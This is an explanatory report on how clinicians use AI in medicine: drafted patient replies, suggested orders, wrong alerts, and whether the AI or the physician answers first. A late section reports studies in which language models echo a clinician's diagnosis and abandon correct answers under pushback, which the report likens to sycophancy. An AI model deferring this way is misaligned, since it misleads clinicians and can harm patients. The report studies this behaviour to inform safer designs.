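If clinicians leave four out of five drafts unused, the errors in those drafts never reach a patient directly, so low adoption rates are somewhat reassuring. Selective use adds more protection if clinicians discard the dangerous drafts rather than just the annoying ones.

Clinicians seem to discard drafts for many reasons besides safety. In the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, they complained about inaccuracy, irrelevant content, an excessively nice tone and too many suggestions to book a visit. At the Dutch hospital, neurologists started with the draft in 95% of replies and gastroenterologists in 30%. Habit and the kinds of questions patients ask probably explain more of that gap than how often the drafts were wrong. A missing question is harder to spot than a gushing tone, because clinicians notice it only if they have thought about the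 case.

A discarded draft may also influence the reply. Both hospitals showed the draft next to the message, so a physician who clicked "start blank reply" could already have read that the problem was probably a stomach bug. Replies that Dutch clinicians started from a blank page had a median word overlap of 16% with the unused draft, but two replies can share few words and still give the same advice.

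The following invented example combines these factors. Suppose clinicians receive 5,000 drafts and use 1,000 of them, and 3% of those they use contain a consequential error, meaning one that could worsen the patient's care. If clinicians miss two thirds of these 30 errors, as in the study by Biro and colleagues, 20 reach patients. A physician who uses ten drafts a day would send one such error about every five working days. The other rows of the table change one or two of the assumptions.

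| Invented case, for 5,000 drafts offered | Drafts used | Consequential errors in them | Share missed | Errors sent to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | Two thirds | 20 |
| Clinicians discard most of the flawed drafts | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 80% | 8 |
| Clinicians use more drafts | 3,000 | 90 (3%) | Two thirds | 60 |
| Clinicians use more drafts, and the drafts are better | 3,000 | 30 (1%) | Two thirds | 20 |

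In the second row, clinicians miss a larger share of the errors because the ones they don't catch at first glance are subtle, but patients are still better off than in the starting case. In the last row, the error rate has fallen by two thirds, but patients receive as many errors as before because clinicians use three times as many drafts. To find the net effect, a hospital would have to subtract from these gross figures the mistakes that the drafts prevented, since physicians also make mistakes in replies they write themselves.

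Nobody has established the true value of the 3%. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician reviewed 100 live drafts from Stanford and found errors in 57. That is far above 3%, but it counts errors of any kind, including breaches of the clinic's usual workflow. The researchers also selected half of the sample because an automated checker had flagged those drafts, although it flagged only about a fifth of drafts in general. The sample was not limited to drafts that clinicians chose to use.

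Low adoption is unlikely to last if drafts improve. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic, the vendor of the record system, scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from two systems managed by the researchers' institution, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians thought they would need less editing. The study did not establish whether any of the drafts were safe. A hospital that has relied on clinicians' reluctance to use drafts will need other protection if they start using more of them.

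### Checks for a clinic that uses drafts

In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, Danielle Bitterman, a researcher on the oncology study, calls human review an essential step but not a complete solution. The errors described above suggest more specific measures, though none of these studies tested them.

The easiest check is for the physician to decide what should happen to the patient before reading the draft, and to note it in a few words, such as "see today", "blood count this week" or "ask about pregnancy". The physician then looks for that action in the draft and adds it if it's missing. This replaces an open-ended search for omissions with a search for one known item. It also helps catch errors of urgency, which a sentence-by-sentence check tends to miss. If the reply promises a test, the physician still has to check and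 place the order separately.

It is hard for physicians to decide what to do before reading the draft when it is already on the screen. A hospital can make this easier by hiding the draft until the physician clicks to open it, or by asking for the intended action first. Even one extra click per message adds up over a full inbox, so a clinic might require the extra step only for messages that report a new symptom.

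Clinics can also switch off drafts for dangerous topics. Stanford's pilot excluded messages that weren't in English, had attachments or were sent on the patient's behalf. These rules weren't based on urgency. The last one would probably have blocked a draft about the child with ketoacidosis, since a parent would have written the message, but it would not have blocked the one about the blood clot.

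A filter that withholds drafts on urgent topics could list chest pain, breathlessness, a swollen leg, sudden weakness, and vomiting in a patient with diabetes, but it would miss a message such as "I've felt tired for three weeks." Asking an LLM to judge which messages are urgent would rely on the same ability that failed in the harmful drafts. A broader rule might also check the medication list and withhold the draft whenever a patient on a blood thinner, insulin or chemotherapy reports any new symptom. This would block many harmless drafts too, but that matters little if clinicians would have ignored most of them anyway. Physicians need to know that the filter can miss urgent messages, or they may take a draft as a sign that the message isn't urgent.

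The remaining errors will be found only if someone audits sent replies. The reviewer should start from the patient's message and ask whether the patient ought to have been seen sooner. If 2% of replies based on drafts go out with a consequential error, as in the starting case of the illustration, a random sample of 150 such replies would have about a 95% chance of including at least one with an error of this kind.

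Automated checkers can help choose which replies to read, but they can't replace the random sample. Comparing each draft with up to five similar messages that clinicians had already answered raised the Stanford checker's exact agreement with a physician's error labels from 33% to 50% on the 100 drafts the physician reviewed. The checker still flagged only 36 drafts, while the physician found errors in 57, so an audit limited to flagged drafts would miss much of what a physician would object to.

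A clinic could test whether AI drafts make care safer or more dangerous by withholding the draft for a random tenth of eligible messages and having a reviewer grade both sets of replies without knowing which had drafts. An audit of drafted replies alone would lack this comparison. If physicians were less likely to tell patients to come in when they had a draft, the reviewer could then judge whether the patients who weren't told to come in had needed to be seen.

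## Checking suggested tests, orders and follow-ups

Software can suggest a test in four ways, each requiring less work from the physician than the one before. It can offer a sentence of advice, leaving the physician to find the test in the ordering system. It can list tests for the physician to tick, or fill in an order for the physician to sign. Finally, it can preselect an order, which goes ahead with the physician's other orders unless someone removes it.

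In the first three designs, the physician must act to order a test, whereas in the fourth, the test is preselected and goes through unless the physician deselects it. An inattentive physician is therefore more likely to miss a needed test in the first three designs and to approve an unneeded one in the fourth.

### One nodule, four designs

In an invented case, a 61-year-old smoker has a chest CT in the emergency department because his physician suspects a clot in the lung. The scan shows no clot, but it shows a 7-millimetre solid nodule, a small round spot. Most such nodules are harmless, but a few are early cancers. Guidelines from the Fleischner Society, which specialises in chest imaging, recommend that a smoker with a single nodule of this size have another CT after 6 to 12 months and a third at 18 to 24 months. He doesn't need a PET scan, which detects active tissue such as cancer,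 because a nodule this small may not show up on one even if it is malignant.

The table shows the likely results if the software wrongly proposes a PET scan and leaves out the repeat CT, and if it correctly proposes the repeat CT.

| Design | What the physician must do | AI wrongly proposes only a PET scan | AI correctly proposes a repeat CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion in text | Find the test and enter the order | The extra work may prevent the PET scan, but nothing prompts the CT | The physician may mean to order the CT later and forget |
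| List to pick from | Tick a box | The physician may tick the PET scan and take the list as complete | The physician orders the CT if it stands out among the other tests |
| Filled-in order | Sign | The physician probably signs for the PET scan | The physician probably signs for the CT, with whatever date the software entered |
| Preselected order | Nothing beyond signing the other orders | The PET scan goes ahead unless someone removes it | The CT goes ahead even if the physician has forgotten the nodule |

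These are predictions, since none of the studies described here compared all four designs using the same suggestion. The man misses the repeat CT in every design if the proposal is wrong, because making an order easier to place doesn't help when the software never suggests the test. When the proposal is right, the preselected order protects him best, because an emergency physician is busy with today's problem and the test isn't due until next year.

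### Advice that leaves the ordering to the physician

Goh and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial of GPT-4 in diagnosis, also tested it on decisions about what to do next. In a 2025 trial in *Nature Medicine*, they randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five vignettes with or without GPT-4, with 46 in each group. Both groups could use their usual reference sources. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may explain part of the gain. The trial shows that generally good advice improves decisions, but it did not test how physicians handle bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors.

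In a real clinic, physicians may never read the AI's advice. Cedars-Sinai Connect is an online urgent care clinic where an AI system asks each patient roughly 25 questions and then suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared these suggestions with physicians' decisions in 461 visits. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 67.1%.

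Physician and AI agreed fully in 56.8% of visits, but this isn't an acceptance rate, because physicians had to scroll down to see the suggestions and nobody recorded whether they did. The study is more useful for showing what physicians and the AI each tend to miss. The reviewers explained their ratings in 111 disagreements where they preferred one side and judged at least one side's choice inadequate or potentially harmful.

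| Reason for the lower rating | Physician at fault | AI at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted a test, or treated without testing | 22.8% | 3.3% |
| Omitted an in-person referral | 15.2% | 5.9% |
| Overlooked a risk factor or warning sign | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Ordered an inappropriate laboratory test | 2.1% | not listed |
| Sent the patient to the emergency department needlessly | not listed | 8.0% |

Physicians' errors were mostly omissions, such as failing to order a urine culture for a patient with repeated infections. Suggestions might have prevented many of these omissions if physicians had noticed and followed them, but they might also have led to more needless emergency visits. Physicians did better when a patient's story changed between the questionnaire and the video call. In those cases, an order the software had filled in from the questionnaire would have been out of date by the time of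 the call.

The comparison probably overstates the AI's performance. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health, which developed the system, funded the study and had employees involved in the review. The sample also excludes 133 visits in which the system's confidence was too low for it to make its usual recommendations.

The tool described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* checks what clinicians have entered in the record, including tests and treatments. It makes its advice harder to miss by requiring them to acknowledge a red warning before continuing, though they can leave the order unchanged. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave the tool to about half of 106 clinicians, and the study covered almost 40,000 visits. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, so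 physicians might benefit less from the tool.

Independent physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 10% fewer errors in choosing tests and 13% fewer in treatment. For tests, that is one fewer visit with an error in every 28, which implies errors in about 32% of visits with the tool and about 36% without it. They also left out important tests less often. But the reviewers worked from written records, so better record-keeping may explain some of the improvement. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

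Under-reliance was the main problem at first. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as clinicians in the comparison group, whose warnings the software logged but did not show. Penda reviewed the warnings and found them generally sound. It then coached clinicians and showed them how their rates of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues', and the rates fell substantially. But ranking clinicians this way also gives them a reason to follow wrong warnings, because doing so improves their ranking too.

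Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. But such reports are a poor way to find omission errors, because nobody has an incident to report when the tool shows a green tick and the clinician stops thinking about a missing test.

### Lists of suggested orders

The best evidence on lists of suggestions comes from a trial of OrderRex, software that learned from past hospital stays which orders tend to go together. In *OrderRex clinical user testing*, Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020) gave 43 physicians five simulated hospital cases, including meningitis and a clot in the lung. In three of the five, chosen at random, the ordering screen showed the software's suggestions. Physicians used the suggestions in 127 of the 129 cases that had them, although they could always search for orders themselves or use the hospital's standard order sets.

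Physicians placed about 9% more orders when suggestions were available (95% confidence interval 1% to 17%), with a median of 16 per case instead of 15. A panel graded the orders from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate). The average grade per order hardly changed (−0.11 points, interval −0.41 to +0.20). The total grade per case rose by 6%, less than the rise in orders, so the extra orders were probably useful but somewhat less so than the rest.

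The trial found no increase in neutral or harmful orders, but it had little chance of detecting harmful ones. The panel graded no order as harmful in one of the five cases, and only one order as harmful in another. The researchers also didn't plant any bad suggestions.

Omissions are a particular risk for software that learns from past orders. In an earlier report on OrderRex, *Physician Usage and Acceptance of a Machine Learning Recommender System* (2020), Chiang, Kumar and colleagues hoped that such tools would reduce errors of omission. The tools should help when one physician forgets a test that most others order, but not when most physicians forget it. If hospitals have often failed to arrange a repeat CT for a lung nodule, the test will seldom appear in the records and will rank low on the list. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the broader danger that the software could promote practices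 that are "common, but not necessarily good".

Lists of suggested tests built from guidelines don't always increase testing. *The effectiveness of interventions to improve laboratory requesting patterns*, a systematic review, describes a Dutch trial by van Wijk and colleagues in primary care. Physicians whose software suggested blood tests based on guidelines ordered 5.5 tests per form, compared with 6.9 for physicians whose form simply offered a limited choice of tests. Ordering fewer tests is an improvement only if the omitted tests were unnecessary. The software was not AI, but the trial shows that a list's effect depends on which tests it includes.

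### What happens to prescriptions when alerts are wrong

Neither of those trials included deliberately wrong suggestions. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested wrong alerts on 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. For each of nine invented patients, the students entered prescriptions from a list of medicines that included one dangerous for that patient. They worked through three cases without alerts and three with correct alerts. In the other three, the software gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead.

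| Share of cases | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

A physician who prescribes the dangerous medicine because no alert appeared makes an omission error, and one who withholds the safe medicine because of a false alert makes a commission error. Only the omission error leaves a signed order here, the reverse of the earlier thyroid example. A hospital that audits only signed orders would therefore miss the patients who went without a medicine they needed.

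The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check alerts against the system's built-in drug reference. Most students followed the wrong alerts anyway. A false alert may also have made them less careful about the other medicines, because software that has just flagged one medicine appears to be checking them all. Longer lists and interruptions did not clearly affect automation bias, although Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review linked the bias to complex tasks.

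The alerts were wrong in half of the cases that had them, which no hospital would accept. If the alerts were wrong in 10% of cases and the students behaved the same way, the students would prescribe the dangerous medicine in about 15% of cases, compared with 49% without alerts, and leave out the safe medicine in about 11%, compared with 7%. On these figures, alerts would reduce dangerous prescriptions overall until they were wrong in about 59% of cases, but they would increase omissions of safe medicines once they were wrong in only about 4%. The second threshold is very uncertain, because the difference between the omission rates without alerts (7.4%) and with correct alerts (5.3%) may be chance, but the gap between the thresholds is large. A hospital could therefore see dangerous prescriptions fall while more patients go without a safe drug.

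Experienced physicians might resist wrong alerts better than students. The benefit of mostly correct alerts is well supported outside the laboratory. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites evidence that electronic ordering with decision support reduces prescribing errors in hospitals.

A wrong diagnosis from software can lead to a wrong order even if the software doesn't suggest orders. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of all cases patients were given unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

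### Plans and orders that need only approval

Google's study of an AI system called g-AMIE comes close to testing filled-in orders, although the physicians approved a plan and a message to the patient instead of signing orders. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had g-AMIE question actors playing patients in 60 text-based cases, without giving them any diagnosis or advice. g-AMIE then wrote a note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message telling the patient what to do next. An experienced primary care physician could edit both, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

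A group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of early-career physicians did the same work as g-AMIE under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians didn't know who or what had prepared each case. They sent the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of g-AMIE's cases, but independent physicians approved of their decisions in only 50%. The independent physicians mostly complained that the reviewers had not edited the notes appropriately.

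This may not be automation bias, because the reviewers didn't know the source of each message and so can't have favoured the AI for being an AI. They also sent 93.3% of the messages drafted by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but only 80% of those drafted by early-career physicians. Reviewers may find it hard to reject a finished plan, whoever prepared it.

An automated grader estimated that g-AMIE's plans included only 38.5% of the next steps that the case writers had specified, slightly more than the 34.1% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and the 32.9% for early-career physicians. Some of the omitted steps may not have been necessary, since a plan can be adequate without every specified step. g-AMIE did particularly well at recommending tests, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants were better at identifying follow-ups. If that pattern held for the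 man with the nodule, g-AMIE would be more likely to recommend the right scan today than the right follow-up scan next year.

Editing did not reliably improve the AI's work. The reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of cases and reduced it in 21.7%, though they harmed its plans less. A hospital that pressed physicians to make more changes might therefore get worse documents. Reviewing a case did take about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in earlier research. The comparison with clinicians is less reliable because they worked under unfamiliar restrictions, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates them.

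When an order is already filled in, the physician also has to check the details. Suppose the software proposes the repeat CT for the man with the nodule but dates it six weeks from now instead of six months. The physician recognises the right test and signs. The scan will be too early to show whether the nodule is growing, and a reassuring result may end the follow-up. Even with the correct date, an order for one CT looks complete but includes no reminder of the third scan at 18 to 24 months. Doses need the same checking. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* names reliance on inappropriate default doses as one possible source of errors in electronic prescribing, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

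Some software that records a visit also drafts orders from the conversation. If the physician tells a patient with a nodule that he needs another scan in six months, the software can draft the CT order before anyone forgets. If neither of them mentions the nodule, the software drafts no order for it, and the physician may assume from the short list of drafted orders that nothing is outstanding. None of the studies described here tested such software.

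### Defaults without AI

Research on preselected orders mainly concerns ordinary software settings. In a randomised study of opioid prescriptions in two emergency departments, Montoy and colleagues (2020) varied the default number of tablets in the order. Across 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the default raised the quantity prescribed by an average of 0.19 tablets. A default of 15 tablets instead of 5 would therefore add about two tablets to the average prescription. Many prescribers evidently changed the default number.

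A 2013 experiment by Probst, Shaffer and Chan is closer to the case of the nodule because it involved yes-or-no decisions rather than quantities. Clinicians chose laboratory tests for hypothetical child patients, and they ordered more tests when the boxes were ticked by default than when they were empty.

Neither study used AI, so physicians can follow a default without believing that a machine has judged the case. Convenience or anchoring on the number on the screen may be enough. The same tendency probably applies to a preselected PET scan, but the size of the effect may differ. Physicians may give an AI's default more weight because the software appears to have chosen it for this patient, or less because they distrust the software.

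AI defaults are also harder to supervise than fixed ones. A committee can review a default of ten tablets once, and if the number is wrong, the same mistake will appear in many prescriptions. An AI system may preselect a different test for each patient, so the physician who signs the order may be the first person to see that choice. The system's mistakes will also be scattered across many kinds of orders.

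### Choosing a design for each kind of order

The right design depends on how often the suggestion is correct and which mistake does more harm. Suppose physicians place 60% of the correct orders and 20% of the wrong ones when the software suggests them as text, but 90% of the correct orders and 70% of the wrong ones go ahead when the software preselects them. The table applies these invented rates to 100 suggestions for a repeat CT, of which 90 are correct, and 100 suggestions for a PET scan, of which 50 are correct.

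| Invented case | Needed scans ordered | Needed scans lost | Unneeded scans ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat CT, suggested in text | 54 | 36 | 2 |
| Repeat CT, preselected | 81 | 9 | 7 |
| PET scan, suggested in text | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| PET scan, preselected | 45 | 5 | 35 |

Preselecting the repeat CT adds 27 needed scans and five unneeded ones. This is probably worthwhile, because an unneeded CT adds a small dose of radiation and some worry, while missing a needed one can delay a cancer diagnosis. Preselecting the PET scan adds 15 needed scans and 25 unneeded ones, some of which will lead to further tests or a biopsy. A hospital might therefore preselect the repeat CT and leave the PET scan as a text suggestion. It could also have the software propose both scans together, so that physicians who approve the first don't overlook the need for the second.

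None of these designs will catch a test that the software fails to propose. To find those omissions, a hospital has to start from the findings instead of the orders. For nodules, it can search the past year's radiology reports for any that call for follow-up and check whether each patient has had a scan or has one booked. The search will also find patients whose physicians saw a correct suggestion but didn't act on it.

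## Choosing when the advice appears

Software can show its advice before the physician has formed a view, wait until the physician has recorded an answer, or keep updating the advice while the patient is still describing the problem. The order matters because physicians can anchor on whichever answer comes first. LLMs do something similar, so an AI given the physician's answer first can shift its own answer towards it.

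A breathless man with a recent knee replacement and a swollen calf may have a clot in his lung, but whichever answers first, the physician or the AI, might suggest heart failure.

| Arrangement | Effect on the physician | Effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers first | Reads "worsening heart failure", looks for signs of it and gives the calf less thought | None, because the AI has seen only the case |
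| Physician answers first | Writes "heart failure" and may defend it when the AI suggests a clot | If the AI sees the physician's answer, it may also put heart failure at the top of its list |
| Advice arrives during the history | Sees "heart failure" after two minutes, asks about weight and sleep, and never asks about recent operations | Works from the conversation, so the operation is missing from its information too |

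Advice that appears while the physician is taking the history can change which facts are collected, so the swollen calf might never be found. In the other two arrangements, the physician and the AI may misjudge the swollen calf, but the information is available to them.

### The AI as first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared AI-first with physician-first diagnosis. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six vignettes from Goh and colleagues' trial of GPT-4 in diagnosis. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4 and could read its diagnoses and next steps before answering. The other 43 first answered using their usual reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could then revise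 their answers.

The AI also produced a synthesis, which was a table of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Physicians who had answered first saw the synthesis right after the AI's own recommendations, but it was optional for the AI-first group.

| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI (first answers of the physician-first group) | 75% |
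| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two arrangements could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to patient care. The evidence for that difference is weaker than the interval suggests, because it was one of several secondary comparisons and the statistical test treated every case as independent although each physician contributed several.

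In the physician-first group, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after the physician saw the AI's answer and fell in 12. Seeing the AI's answer first may have misled as many physicians, or more, but nobody could count them because no answers were recorded before they saw the AI's.

### Who is right when they disagree

The AI in this trial scored well above the unaided physicians, so presenting its advice in a way that made physicians follow it more often would tend to raise their scores. With a worse AI, the same presentation could lower them. *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays and saw the AI's advice either from the start or only after recording a provisional answer. Those who recorded an answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

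The timing of the AI's advice can help or hurt, as an invented example shows. Suppose a physician working alone would disagree with the AI in 30 of 100 cases, and either the physician or the AI is right in each of those 30. The physician ends up with the AI's answer in 70% of them if the AI answers first, but in only 40% if the physician does.

| Who is right in the 30 disagreements | Right answers, AI first | Right answers, physician first |
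|---|---|---|
| AI in 20, physician in 10 | 17 | 14 |
| AI in 10, physician in 20 | 13 | 16 |

The AI-first arrangement does better here whenever the AI is right in more than half of its disagreements with physicians. A hospital can estimate that share before choosing an arrangement by running the AI on past cases with known outcomes and counting how often it was right when it and the treating physician disagreed.

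Physicians who read the advice first do not always follow it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, critical care physicians saw the advice before committing to a decision. Those shown a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, although following every recommendation would have given only 31.8%. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a better treatment close to it. The advice still made physicians more likely to pick the recommended treatment (26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians), and the increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

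### When the AI sees the physician's answer

The prompt in Everett's trial instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the answers seem to have influenced it anyway. In a sample of 29 physician-first encounters, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time. The figure was 3% for lists the AI had written without seeing the physicians' answers. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

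That sample covered only two vignettes, but a larger test found the same drift. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave GPT-4o the trial's cases, with and without the physicians' answers. GPT-4o's lists included at least three of a physician's diagnoses 8.3% of the time without those answers and 79.4% of the time with them.

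If the physician writes "heart failure" and the AI then includes it in its list, the AI may only be repeating the physician's diagnosis, but the table still records an agreement. This undermines the synthesis, much as sycophancy undermines a summary.

Echoing is most harmful when the physician is wrong. Lopez and colleagues also tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. When given a clinician's reasoning that left out the right diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

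A model that resists the physician may also reject valid corrections. In a further test, a simulated clinician argued against the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o gave up a right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time and always switched from a wrong one to the right one, so its agreement is almost no evidence of who is right. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on gave up a right diagnosis 6–7% of the time, but accepted a correction only 26–28% of the time.

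Software can keep the AI from echoing the physician by having it answer from the case alone, storing that answer, and showing it only after the physician has committed to one, so that neither anchors on the other's answer. Everett and colleagues did not test this version, so their 82% may understate what a physician-first arrangement can achieve.

Some physicians will still want to share their own idea with a chatbot. Lopez and colleagues found that admitting doubt helps. When they added "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the misleading input, the three models they tested listed the right diagnosis about as often as they had without any input, or slightly more often.

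### Time pressure and reluctance to revise

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images on their own, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. Few can have remembered their first figures by then, let alone felt bound by them, so they were effectively working AI-first in the second round, and the experiment doesn't really test the effect of answering first. It is more useful for showing how strongly the AI's estimate influences experts under time pressure, because half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

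| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Mean error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the expert's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The weights come from a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a blend of the two earlier ones, much like the weight of advice. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the rise from 0.41 to 0.48 as stronger anchoring under time pressure. Part of the rise may be reasonable, since hurried experts made larger errors alone and so had more reason to rely on the AI. But reasonable reliance doesn't explain why experts still moved toward the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own.

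The estimate affects care at 25% tumour cells, because direct DNA sequencing of a sample with fewer can give a false negative. The AI brought the average estimate closer to the truth, but experts who followed it across the 25% line were wrong more often than right. In 67 of 560 readings, the expert switched to the AI's side of the line, against their own earlier estimate. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (the 7% of readings reported earlier) overturned a right answer. Some experts would have switched without AI, but how many is unknown because no group repeated the task unaided.

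Rosbach and colleagues also describe the pathologists as reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was right. The 67 moves in 560 readings are weak evidence for this, because the AI agreed with the expert in some of those readings. More experienced experts, and those more confident in their solo estimates, did give the AI less weight, which protects them from its errors but also makes them miss some of its corrections.

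A recorded answer could make this reluctance worse. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (specialists in rehabilitation), argues that late advice leads physicians to compare it directly with what they have already decided. This makes a contradiction stand out, and senior physicians in particular may feel that it threatens their professional identity. The veterinary radiologists fit this account in one respect, since those who had committed to an answer first were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

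Everett's trial suggests that physicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can still revise it. Of the 43 participants who answered first, 14 never discussed the case with the AI beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed something after reading its output. They had listed up to three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, which may be easier to revise than a single diagnosis. A form that asks for a working diagnosis could also ask for alternatives.

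### Advice during the consultation

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested advice that arrives while the physician is still asking questions. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients voiced by an LLM, using cases chosen to be difficult. In 140 consultations, picked at random, an AI assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions and examinations to consider. In the other 120, the physician had no help and could not look anything up. After each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses.

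At least one of the physician's diagnoses was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between physicians and cases (difference 12.3 points, 95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct more often with the assistant (57.0%) than without it (47.8%), but this difference could be due to chance. Physicians in practice can search guidelines or ask a colleague, so the benefit over ordinary care is probably smaller. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

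The assistant also ran during the consultations without help, but physicians could not see its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's leading diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. The matches with hidden suggestions occurred because hard cases mislead physicians and software in the same way. The 17-point difference is therefore a better estimate of over-reliance than the 55.8% figure, though it is uncertain (−2.7 to 36.8).

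Physicians did 7.7 points worse with the assistant in the easiest quarter of cases and 43.9 points better in the hardest quarter. A running list of alternatives might well distract a physician who already has the right answer. But Cusacovich and colleagues, who treat the pattern as a hypothesis, sorted the cases by how well physicians had done without help. If unaided physicians got lucky on a case, it would count as easy and also make the assistant look harmful.

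The study measured diagnoses, consultation time and physicians' ratings. The risk specific to this arrangement is that the list changes which questions physicians ask, and these outcomes don't show whether it did.

### What answering first costs

In Everett's trial, a case took 688 seconds when the physician answered first and 631 when the AI answered first. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. Over 20 such cases a day, having the physician answer first would add between 19 and 31 minutes. Writing a brief answer, such as "blood count this week", before opening a draft reply would take far less time.

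Radiologists face a similar trade-off. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies of older detection software in which readers finished sooner but performed only slightly worse when they saw the software's marks from the start. However, many of these studies tested a single task.

Answering first is also much less useful if an AI wrote the summary the physician reads. A physician who commits to heart failure after reading summary A of the breathless man's record, which doesn't mention his calf, has not formed an independent view. If the second-opinion AI works from the same summary, it will probably agree. The physician can reduce this problem by talking to the patient or reading the latest notes before opening the summary. The software should also give the second-opinion AI the original notes.

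### Which tasks suit answering first

The case for answering first is strongest for reading images, especially when the AI may miss a finding. The breast-screening readers described earlier found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked with it than when they worked without it. Readers who mark suspicious areas before seeing the AI's prompts would have to deliberately delete a finding to miss it. This benefit is an inference, since that experiment didn't vary the order, and the direct evidence on order comes from 19 veterinary radiologists. The greater independence of readers who answer first would also be a handicap if the AI reads images better than they do.

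For diagnosis from a written case with a strong LLM, the evidence slightly favors showing the AI's advice first. Everett's AI-first group did at least as well as the physician-first group and took no longer. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order helps physicians handle wrong advice better. A hospital might still have physicians answer first in a sample of cases and record those answers, so that it can count how often the AI corrects them and how often it misleads them.

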